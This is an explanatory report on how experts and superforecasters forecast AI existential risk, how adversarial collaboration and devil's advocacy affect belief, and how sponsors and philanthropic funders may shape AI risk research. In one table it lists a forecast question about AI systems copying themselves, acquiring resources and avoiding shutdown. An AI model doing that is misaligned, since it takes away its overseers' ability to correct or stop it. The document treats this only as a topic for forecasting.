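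### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and the others experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war, biological threats and climate change. They refined their views in teams and wrote up the arguments, then forecast many dangers over several time spans. Open Philanthropy did not specifically fund the tournament, although it later gave the organisers a prize for it.

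The institute offered prizes for good written arguments and rewarded accuracy. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to pay the forecasters, so for dates after 2030 it used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also earned points for correctly predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say. This gives people a reason to understand their opponents, but it would not have rewarded a participant who alone was right about 2100.

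Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reported that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median was 12% among AI experts and 2.13% among superforecasters. About 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters answered these questions.

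Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts also gave lower risk estimates. Among the top fifth of experts by that measure, only five people, the median estimate for extinction was 0.24%. This is weak evidence that better judges worry less, both because the group was so small and because superforecasters led on the measure mainly by being better at predicting one another. They are a small group who often discuss forecasts together.

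After four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, thought this would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but made more sense if they were looking for confirmation, which is safer when forecasts won't be scored in anyone's lifetime. As support, the researchers noted that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were.

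Scott Alexander suggested a simpler explanation in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. Many participants, possibly including some of the AI experts, had barely encountered the arguments about human extinction from AI, and they had to discuss them alongside dozens of other questions. Another reader complained that discussion dwindled over the months. If so, the tournament tested whether people change their minds after a fairly shallow argument.

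The two groups disagreed less about spending than you would expect from their probabilities. When the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### How the short-term forecasts fared

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened on four measures of AI progress.

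| Measure of AI progress | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

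Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. A single surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, would explain all four results. The experts' advantage is therefore probably closer to what one result gives, between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, than to the 65 to 1 obtained by multiplying the probabilities as though the results were independent.

The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on green technology. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the real figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple extrapolation of existing trends. Accuracy on these questions was not correlated with any particular view of the long-run risks.

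The early results give some reason to trust the experts more on how fast AI will improve, but little reason to trust them more on extinction. Different views about speed explain only part of the disagreement over extinction. Hadshar reports a survey taken after the tournament in which superforecasters had to assume that AGI arrived by 2070. Their median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, still well below the experts' median, which rose from 2% to 6%.

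### The collaboration of 2023

The institute's next trial addressed the complaint about shallow argument. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration that ran through April and May 2023 with 22 people. Eleven were sceptics from the tournament who had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and nine of these were superforecasters. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom the organisers expected to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. The study counted only extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years, as an existential catastrophe.

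The institute paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week, whatever they concluded, and some worked longer without pay. Over eight weeks the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator, in which they had to summarise each other's views. They also argued on a private forum and looked for "cruxes", meaning events by 2030 that would change their minds about the risk by 2100. They came up with about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the best into forecasting questions.

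| Median probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

In bits, the gap shrank from 8.4 to 7.7. Even that overstates the arguments' effect. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public were reacting to AI after GPT-4's release. Only one clearly cited a substantive point about the risk, concerning how often humans had driven other species extinct. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

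Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists matched well. Sceptics knew that the concerned group thought alignment was technically hard and that commercial incentives discouraged caution, and the concerned group knew that sceptics thought killing everyone would be difficult and distrusted long chains of theory. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that being able to list an argument does not prove that someone appreciates its strength. Three participants in the concerned group were also dissatisfied with the sceptics.

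The search for cruxes was more productive. This table shows how each group's median risk estimate would change after some of the events. Each figure is a separate median, so the rows may not add up exactly.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1.00% / 0.10% |
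| Superforecasters as a group revise their view of AI risk | 30% | 5% | 28% / 17% | 1.00% / 0.02% |
| Respected alignment researchers become much less worried | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| US economic growth averages more than 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

The two sides expected the METR question to close only about 5% of the gap between them, even though it was one of the best questions for bringing them together. Part of the reason is that someone who puts a risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%. Learning about economic growth, which people often treat as an important sign, would not change the estimate of the typical member of either group.

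Both groups cared a great deal about whether people they already trusted changed their minds. Of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers, seven said they would not have changed their views at all if those researchers had stopped worrying. One said that the researchers had not convinced him so far, so he saw no obvious reason to change his mind if they changed theirs. A sponsor who wants to persuade one group might do better to find a dissenter within it than to hire an advocate from the other.

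The two groups were closer on the distant future. Both gave AI about a 90% chance of surpassing human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. The concerned group saw a 40% chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics saw 30%, with severe harm including extinction and collapses in population or wellbeing. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics expected it in 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived.

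Open Philanthropy, which took the risk seriously, paid for the project, and its staff recommended some of the concerned participants and some of the material the sceptics read. If this biased the exchange, it had little effect, since the sceptics barely changed their views and the concerned participants moved closer to the sceptics' position.

The trial also had no judge. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, opponents argue to inform a third person and aren't expected to persuade each other, just as a prosecutor isn't expected to persuade the defence. Rosenberg and colleagues instead measured the beliefs of the people who were arguing. Testing whether the payments improved judgement would require showing the exchange to undecided readers, or to the sponsor, and comparing their forecasts with those of people who had read a single neutral review.

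*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), the journal version published that December, has a subtitle about the limits of adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had tried the method in their own fields. About 34% reported that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. AI may be an unusually hard subject for the method, because opponents can't run an experiment together on the year 2100, as those scholars often could on their own questions.

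### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

Finding and paying a real opponent takes effort, so organisations often ask one of their own people to argue the other side. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has tested whether a devil's advocate works as well as someone who really disagrees. She described one experiment in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and exchanged arguments with what seemed to be three other people, though the experimenters had written all the arguments in advance. Two of the others always agreed with the participant that compensation should be low. The third either also agreed, sincerely argued for high compensation, or argued for it because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

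The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical words, so any difference in their effect had to come from what participants believed about the speaker. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted them and separated original ideas from repetitions of what others had said. The devil's advocate mostly prompted people to think of more support for the view they already held.

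In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced. They compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to agree with it. The sincere dissenter did better than all three.

Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending. A true believer persists, responds to objections and makes others wonder what they have missed. When the dissenter is only playing a role, people feel they have considered the other side and can end up more confident than before.

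These were short laboratory exercises, and a compensation award has no correct answer to check judgements against. More or better ideas do not guarantee a more accurate forecast. Fixing the words in advance also removed one likely advantage of real sceptics, who usually know better arguments than someone who has only just prepared the case. The comparison also does not show that assigned dissent is worthless. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro had 25 groups work on a complicated planning task using one of two kinds of organised dissent. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions, though more slowly, than groups using "dialectical inquiry", in which people debate a plan against a rival plan built on opposite assumptions. But no group in that comparison had a sincere dissenter.

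### Paying a sceptic who means it

Paying someone who already disagrees partly avoids this weakness. They know the literature, care about the answer and are likely to keep working beyond the hours the fee covers. Several participants in the 2023 collaboration worked unpaid hours.

In the experiment by Nemeth and colleagues, the devil's advocate who was known to agree with the assigned position is the closest laboratory equivalent to a sincere sceptic on a contract. That person still did worse than a dissenter who had not been assigned a role. Assigning the position seems to do some damage by itself, perhaps because listeners can tell themselves that the speaker would have said it whatever they believed. But the experiment varied only the role, not the pay. Paying critics for their time without telling them what to conclude might do less harm than an unpaid assignment to oppose.

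A sponsor can make participants' sincerity easier to believe by choosing people whose views were on record before any money was offered. The sceptics of 2023 had all submitted their forecasts during the tournament. But the sponsor still decides which sceptics to invite, and may be more comfortable with a mild or agreeable one than with the one who has the strongest case.

Bonuses like those in *Advocates* make it harder for opponents to stay sincere. Suppose the opponent hired to argue that the risk is overstated becomes convinced, halfway through, that it isn't. Under the contract in the example, admitting this means giving up any chance of $41,667, so a sincere sceptic has a reason to continue as a devil's advocate. The concerned participants who lowered their estimates in 2023 lost no money by doing so, because the institute paid them by the hour. But hourly pay gives no extra reward for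 finding the evidence that settles a question, so a sponsor has to decide whether lack of effort or lack of candour is the bigger problem.

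## How a sponsor's money changes the published record

Readers can rarely tell from a single sponsored paper whether the sponsor's interests affected it, so researchers look for the funding effect across many studies. They often measure it by dividing the share of sponsored studies that favour the sponsor by the share of independent studies that do. If 65 of 100 sponsored studies and 50 of 100 independent studies favour the sponsor, the ratio is 1.3.

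A ratio above 1 can arise without anyone lying, because sponsors can influence what researchers study, how they study it, which results get published, who gets funding and who sees the data.

### What a sponsor can choose

Some sponsors steer research towards questions that don't threaten them. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a survey of projects sponsored by the food industry. Of these, 40% focused on lack of exercise and only 10% on highly processed food, although both can contribute to obesity. The tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper of the US National Cancer Institute, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) points out that there was nothing wrong with his methods. Cigarette makers valued the finding because it gave them something else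 to blame for lung cancer.

A sponsor can also choose a favourable design. In a 2006 overview of clinical trials, most company-funded trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. Even a faultless trial of this kind may not show whether a competitor's drug works better.

Statistical thresholds matter too. In a 2025 article on technology research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues contrast two studies involving Meta. One, on the benefits of Facebook for well-being, counted a result as significant at p < 0.1, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong less than 10% of the time. The other found that votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6% among people who left the platform before the 2020 election. Its p-value rose from 0.015 to 0.076 after a correction for the number of outcomes tested, so the researchers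 did not count the result as significant. They were right to make the correction, but even the corrected figure would have met the threshold used in the well-being study.

A sponsor may decide which results the public sees. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents to support their allegation that the company had deleted or edited evidence of risks to children from its virtual-reality products. Meta replied that any deletions would have been made to protect minors' privacy.

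A company may control the only relevant data. Every design in the 2020 election experiments needed Meta's approval, and the outside observer called this "independence by permission". During the study period, Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, so the academics' experiments tested a platform with less of it than usual. The journal's reviewers and editors did not know about the measures. AI companies have similar control over records of how their unreleased models behave.

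### One set of studies, two sponsors

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people succeed at a dangerous laboratory task 50% of the time without AI, and that access to an AI model raises this to 60%. Researchers call the difference "uplift". If a study gives the model to 10 people, there is about a 37% chance that five or fewer will succeed and the study will find no uplift. With 100 people, the chance that 50 or fewer will succeed is only about 3%.

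A sponsor that wants to report no uplift and can afford 1,000 participants is better off paying for 100 studies of ten people than ten studies of 100. About 37 of the smaller studies would show no uplift, while there is a 76% chance that none of the larger ones would.

A sponsor that wants to cause alarm could use the same 100 studies. Suppose it looks for an uplift of at least 20 percentage points, twice the true figure.

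| | Sponsor wants "no uplift" | Sponsor wants alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Result it can use | 50% or fewer succeed | 70% or more succeed |
| Chance in a 10-person study | 37% | 38% |
| Chance in a 100-person study | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Usable studies out of 100 small ones | 37 | 38 |
| Average success rate in the usable studies | 44% | 76% |

Someone who saw only the first sponsor's selection would think the model made people worse at the task, while someone who saw only the second's would think the uplift was 26 points. Each selection contains honest data on more than 350 people. The other 25 studies, in which exactly six out of ten people succeeded, gave the right answer but were of no use to either sponsor.

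The example assumes everyone already knows the 50% baseline. If each small study also had to measure it, using ten more people working without the model, its chance of finding no uplift would rise to 41%.

### Selective sharing and biased production

Weatherall and colleagues modeled how such selections affect belief. In their model, scientists test a new action that succeeds slightly more or slightly less often than an alternative known to work half the time, and they share their results with one another. Policy makers do no research but hear from some of the scientists, and they start out doubting that the new action is better. A propagandist sees every result and wants to keep the policy makers doubting.

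The propagandist has two strategies, both taken from the history of the tobacco industry. Selective sharing means passing on independent studies that happen to support the wrong conclusion. Biased production means running sound studies and publishing only those with convenient results.

Everyone in the model updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule. If the new action succeeds with probability 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε, a study with x successes in n trials multiplies the odds in favour of the higher figure by

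((1 + 2ε) / (1 − 2ε))²ˣ⁻ⁿ.

In the AI example, suppose one theory is that the model raises success to 60% and the other is that it lowers success to 40%, so ε is 0.1. Each success multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each failure divides them by 1.5, so only successes minus failures matters. If the first theory is true and 20 teams each test 10 people, the average team reports six successes and four failures, a net score of +2. About one team in six sees fewer than five successes. The propagandist therefore has 3.3 studies to pass on, on average, with a mean score of −2.8 and a total of −9.4.

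A policy maker who hears directly from four teams gets +8 from them and −9.4 from the propagandist, and drifts towards the wrong theory. With five teams, the policy maker gets +10 from them and drifts slowly towards the right theory. If every team tested 100 people, only one study in 60 would favour the wrong theory, and hearing from a single team would easily be enough to move the policy maker towards the right one.

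In many of the simulations, the scientists settled on the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite. Adding scientists often made things worse if each policy maker still heard from the same number of them, because the propagandist then had a larger number of misleading results to share. The model lets policy makers count a study twice if they hear about it from both a scientist and the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed this feature, the propagandist had less influence but the pattern was similar.

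Biased production works best with tiny studies. In the extreme case, a propagandist with 1,000 participants would run 1,000 one-person studies and publish only the 400 or so failures. But selective sharing is often more effective and costs much less. It is also harder to detect, because the independent researchers whose work a company or campaign group circulates may have no conflict of interest.

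Journalists can unintentionally have a milder form of the same effect. In another version of the model, a journalist always reported one study from each side. Policy makers still approached the truth, but they never did better than if the journalist had picked two studies at random, and their progress was often much slower.

The policy makers in this model are gullible because they treat the propagandist's studies as a fair sample. If one of them knew that 20 teams were at work and that the propagandist passed on every unfavourable study, receiving only three would be strong evidence that the AI model does provide uplift, since about 13 of the 20 would be unfavourable under the wrong theory. Real readers can seldom reason this way because they don't know how many studies exist.

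### Funding people who already agree

A sponsor can also shift the record by choosing whom to fund. Holman and Bruner (2017) show this in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* with a case from cardiology. In the late 1970s, some cardiologists judged drugs by whether they made the heartbeat regular, because irregular heartbeats bring on most heart attacks. Trials could measure this in days or weeks. A more cautious group around Bernard Lown at Harvard counted deaths, which took years.

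Drug companies funded researchers who used the quicker method, such as Joel Morganroth, who had favoured it before he worked with them. With the money, they published prolifically and went on to write textbooks and sit on government advisory panels. Another early enthusiast, Robert Winkle, lost his company contracts after he identified potentially deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

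Holman and Bruner then modelled a community of 20 scientists comparing a drug that works 45% of the time against no treatment, which works 50% of the time. The scientists use different methods, some of which make the drug look better than it is. A company funds anyone whose method overstates the drug's success rate by more than a set amount, and the money lets them run more trials. When a scientist leaves, a newcomer copies the method of an existing scientist, most likely one who runs many trials. Nobody changes their mind because of the money, but the more the company spent, the less often the community settled on the right answer. When everyone began with the same method, the money had no such effect.

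Public funding made matters worse when it went to the most productive scientists, because company money had helped make them productive. It helped when the public funder ignored work the company had paid for. *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) doubts that a public funder could reliably identify such work. It also objects that the company in the original model knew in advance how each scientist's method would perform. In the paper's own version, the company had to learn this from results and still moved the consensus. Funding scientists at random seemed to counteract the effect.

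The sponsor in these models doesn't have to be a company or want reassuring results. AI evaluators also disagree about methods. Some test an AI system as the public would use it, while others give it extra tools and many attempts, which tends to reveal more of its dangerous abilities. A company that funded only the first group would make the published record more reassuring, and a worried foundation that funded only the second would make it more alarming, even if no grantee ever kept quiet for fear of losing a grant.

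### Evidence from medicine and tobacco

Medicine has the best measurements of this effect, because most clinical trial reports declare who paid and many are similar enough to compare. The standard summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane systematic review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues. It covered 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

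Sponsored studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). Their conclusions also matched their results less often. Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

The usual checks for bias did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most of these checks and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. A reader who used the checks to decide which studies to trust would have missed the problem.

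These ratios could also arise because companies pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, addressed this by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across the whole sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved than when it was tested against the same alternatives without the manufacturer.

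Companies did test better drugs, which is the innocent explanation, and they also chose weaker drugs for comparison. Neither explains the 49% gap, because Oostrom compared trials that tested the same set of drugs. Differences in dose, trial length and patients did not explain it either. The gap shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials, and selective publication accounted for most of it. The gap was also smaller for trials registered in advance, which are harder to leave unpublished.

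In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 reviews of whether passive smoking is harmful. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that it was not, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). Once Barnes and Bero took industry ties into account, a review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status did not predict its conclusion.

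The ratios for drugs and tobacco are not directly comparable. If independent trials already favour a drug half the time, the ratio cannot exceed two, however biased the sponsored trials are. Reviewers of passive smoking also had more freedom than someone running a drug trial, because they could choose which studies to emphasise and decide how much evidence was enough. Assessments of AI risk usually leave at least as much to judgement, so the modest ratio from drug trials may be a poor guide to them. However, the tobacco industry was running a deliberate campaign, so its reviewers are an extreme case.

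### What researchers have measured in technology

Bak-Coleman and colleagues' 2025 article collects examples and arguments but does not estimate a funding effect. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) came closest to measuring one in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*. They took 295 articles on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals, and searched public records for ties between the authors and Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. They counted funding, employment and joint work with company staff within the three to five years that the journals' disclosure policies cover.

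Company ties were found for 49% of the articles, but only 20% of the articles disclosed any. A third of the papers with academic editors had an editor with ties. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration. Articles with ties received about twice as much attention as the rest.

The definition of a tie is broad enough to include an author who had once written a paper with a Microsoft employee and was now studying Twitter, so the 49% is not a count of compromised papers. The figure is also too low in one respect, because public records miss most funding. When the researchers checked editors' CVs, they found that public sources had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company funded an editor. Outsiders cannot check the ties because the researchers have not released their data, which would identify individuals.

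The researchers came closest to finding a funding effect in the choice of topics. Industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms behave. This fits the worry that companies draw attention to users and away from products. But the researchers did not test whether articles with industry ties reached more favourable conclusions than independent articles on the same topic.

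The largest study of AI papers is *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias*, by Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025). They examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences and identified funders from the acknowledgements. The share of papers with company funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, the median company-funded paper received 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none.

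Company-funded work gets more attention, but the evidence does not show why. Companies produce software and datasets that other researchers have to cite, and they may fund people who are already prominent. Funding also explains little of the variation in citations between papers. Gnewuch and colleagues describe their correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations as 13.3% of the variance, but the share of variance is the square of the correlation, which is under 2%.

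Other work counts authors' ties to industry. Bosten and Kleinberg's *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) tracks the proportion of papers on language processing with at least one author from industry. Gnewuch and colleagues cite an earlier study in which, in top AI journals, 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social implications had an author with financial ties to a large technology company. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that an industry facing regulation has an interest in making the evidence less clear, and cites a policy article on which five of the 17 authors had undisclosed company affiliations. *Pitfalls* does not compare the conclusions of people with and without such ties.

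No published study appears to have taken a large set of AI risk assessments, recorded who paid for each, and checked whether company money goes with lower estimates of danger or donations from worried philanthropists with higher ones. The evidence from medicine makes such effects plausible, but it does not show how large they are.

### Selection or influence

Even if someone did find such a pattern, sponsors could reply that they had chosen good researchers. This objection is serious when a sponsor can pay for the best people and the truth happens to suit it. But good researchers can still use a misleading method, as the competent cardiologists funded by the drug companies did.

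If a sponsor admitted to choosing researchers who already agreed with it, that would clear them of changing their views for money, but the literature would still be one-sided. Whether the sponsor selected or influenced a researcher therefore matters when judging that person's integrity, but either is a reason to worry about the literature as a whole.

Assigning the payer at random is the clearest way to tell whether sponsors change experts' conclusions or just choose experts who already agree with them. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* describes an experiment in which researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files and score how dangerous each offender was. The researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution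 tended to give higher risk scores. Because the sides were assigned at random, the choice of experts cannot explain the difference. The experts were also trained and used standard scoring systems, which should leave less room for bias than an open-ended question about AI.

A similar experiment on AI risk would need two stages. In the first, a neutral funder would pay a pool of evaluators to judge whether a set of safety reports supported their conclusions. An AI company and a group campaigning for a pause would then each name the evaluators it wanted to hire. Any difference between the judgments of a sponsor's chosen evaluators and those of the rest of the pool would be due to selection. In the second stage, each sponsor would pay a random half of its chosen evaluators to judge new reports, and the neutral funder would pay the other half. Any difference between the two halves' judgments would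 be due to the sponsor's influence.

Suppose the whole pool of reviewers finds fault with 50% of the reports, while the reviewers the company picks find fault with 30% when the neutral funder pays them and 20% when the company does. Selection then accounts for 20 percentage points of the gap and influence for 10. To have an 80% chance of detecting that 10-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment would need about 290 independent judgements in each half. Few people are qualified to judge such reports, so each would have to judge several, and one person's judgements are not fully independent. The experiment would also miss any results that sponsors withhold. Counting those would require a list of studies compiled before the results came in.

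## Philanthropic funding of risk research and the critics who depend on it

Foundations and wealthy donors pay for much of the research on catastrophic AI risk, and one of them gives more than all the others combined. Some researchers worry that people who need this money keep their doubts to themselves. Other critics go further and say that there would be little alarm about AI without the money.

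### One large funder

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for grant seekers, compares eleven funders. Many of its figures are estimates, and it counts some money twice because the funders give to one another. It also uses a different count of Coefficient's grants.

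| Funder | Given in 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 72% | $1 billion | 56% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | 11% | $350 million | 20% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 6% | $30 million | 2% |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | 5% | $100 million | 6% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | $250 million | 14% |
| The other six | $29 million | 5% | $50 million | 3% |

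If you picked two of these dollars at random, the chance that both came from the same funder would be 54% for 2025 and 38% for 2026. Funding is becoming less concentrated, but partly because AI is making donors rich. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Macroscopic was an early investor in Anthropic. For a researcher who thinks Coefficient is too worried about AI, the alternative funder may therefore be one that owns part of an AI company.

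Most of the money Coefficient Giving distributes comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Other donors supplied a little over $200 million of the roughly $1 billion it directed to all causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

More donors would not necessarily mean more independent judgement. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient's AI teams, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years. According to the post, most of that money is held up because there are so few advisers. At Coefficient, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

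Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, thinks the best test of concentration is whether another funder could take over if the main one left. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (Lewars, 2026), he argues that for many grantees none could. He has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" Lewars discloses a conflict of interest, since he runs an advisory firm and a small fund, but Coefficient Giving had already conceded part of his case. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes the funder's share of the field's philanthropy as concentrated and invites other donors to correct its blind spots. It adds that many of the funder's top grantees don't want any single source to provide most of their money.

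No funder appears to publish the share of its grants that goes to people who doubt the danger of AI, and that share would be hard to define. Open Philanthropy's *Princeton University AI R&D Benchmark* records a grant of $863,143 for a project led by Arvind Narayanan, a co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*. The grant funded a test of how well AI can do AI research, which is useful to people on either side. It would count as sceptical work if classified by the recipient's opinions, but not if classified by its purpose. In 2023, Open Philanthropy awarded $300,000 in prizes for challenges to its views on AI, which are easier to classify. The prizes came to less than 0.2% of what it committed to AI safety the following year, though prizes are only one way to pay sceptics.

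### The chilling-effect argument

A chilling effect is criticism withheld or softened for fear of losing money or position. The argument that philanthropy has this effect on AI risk research has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A few funders supply most of the money.
2. The people who run them share many beliefs about AI.
3. Many of the researchers best able to criticise those beliefs need grants from these funders.
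4. Those researchers think that criticism would make a grant less likely.
5. Therefore some criticism never appears, and the funders' beliefs look better supported than they are.

The figures above support the claim about concentration. On shared beliefs, *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, traces the field's culture to effective altruism, the online rationalist community and transhumanism, which welcomes a "post-human" future. It also reports the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". But Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient, the field's largest funder, wrote in his 2025 letter that he was at first sceptical that work on AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. He has moved towards their view, and says that people who expected AGI soon have made much more accurate predictions than he did. Funders can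 come to share a belief because evidence persuades them, as well as by hiring people who already hold it.

Some critics depend on grants much more than others. A tenured professor can publish a critique and keep the job, while a junior researcher at a grant-funded institute may not be able to. The critics with the least to lose are therefore often outside the field and may know its arguments less well.

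The argument requires only that researchers expect funders to punish critics, even if no funder would. Suppose a researcher with a $100,000 grant thinks a critical paper has a 2% chance of costing them the grant. The expected loss is $2,000, and a good paper may well be worth that. The director of the researcher's institute, which gets $5 million from the same funder, might see a 2% risk of losing all of it. That is an expected loss of $100,000 for a paper that will mostly bring credit to someone else, so the director has a stronger reason to discourage the paper than the researcher has to abandon it.

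### Cremer and Kemp

Something like this seems to have happened to Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who released *Democratising Risk*, a paper about existential risk in general, including AI, in December 2021. They argued that the field's dominant approach, which they called techno-utopian, built contested moral values into its analysis.

Cremer described the reaction in an accompanying post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (Cremer, 2021). The paper had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of them chosen because they were likely to disagree. She wrote that she and her co-author had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the dispute. Some people, often senior scholars, told them privately that criticising central figures in effective altruism would make it impossible to get money from funders such as Open Philanthropy. According to Cremer,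 the same people tried to prevent publication. Others said they agreed with the paper but asked her not to name them.

She thought that a field in which people feared retaliation from funders was neither free nor fair, though she wrote, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted."

Several funders replied within days. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, said he was sorry and offered to help fund in-depth critiques. One grantmaker promised not to hold such criticism against the authors or their institutions in any decision he made. Another wrote that whoever had warned the authors "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy".

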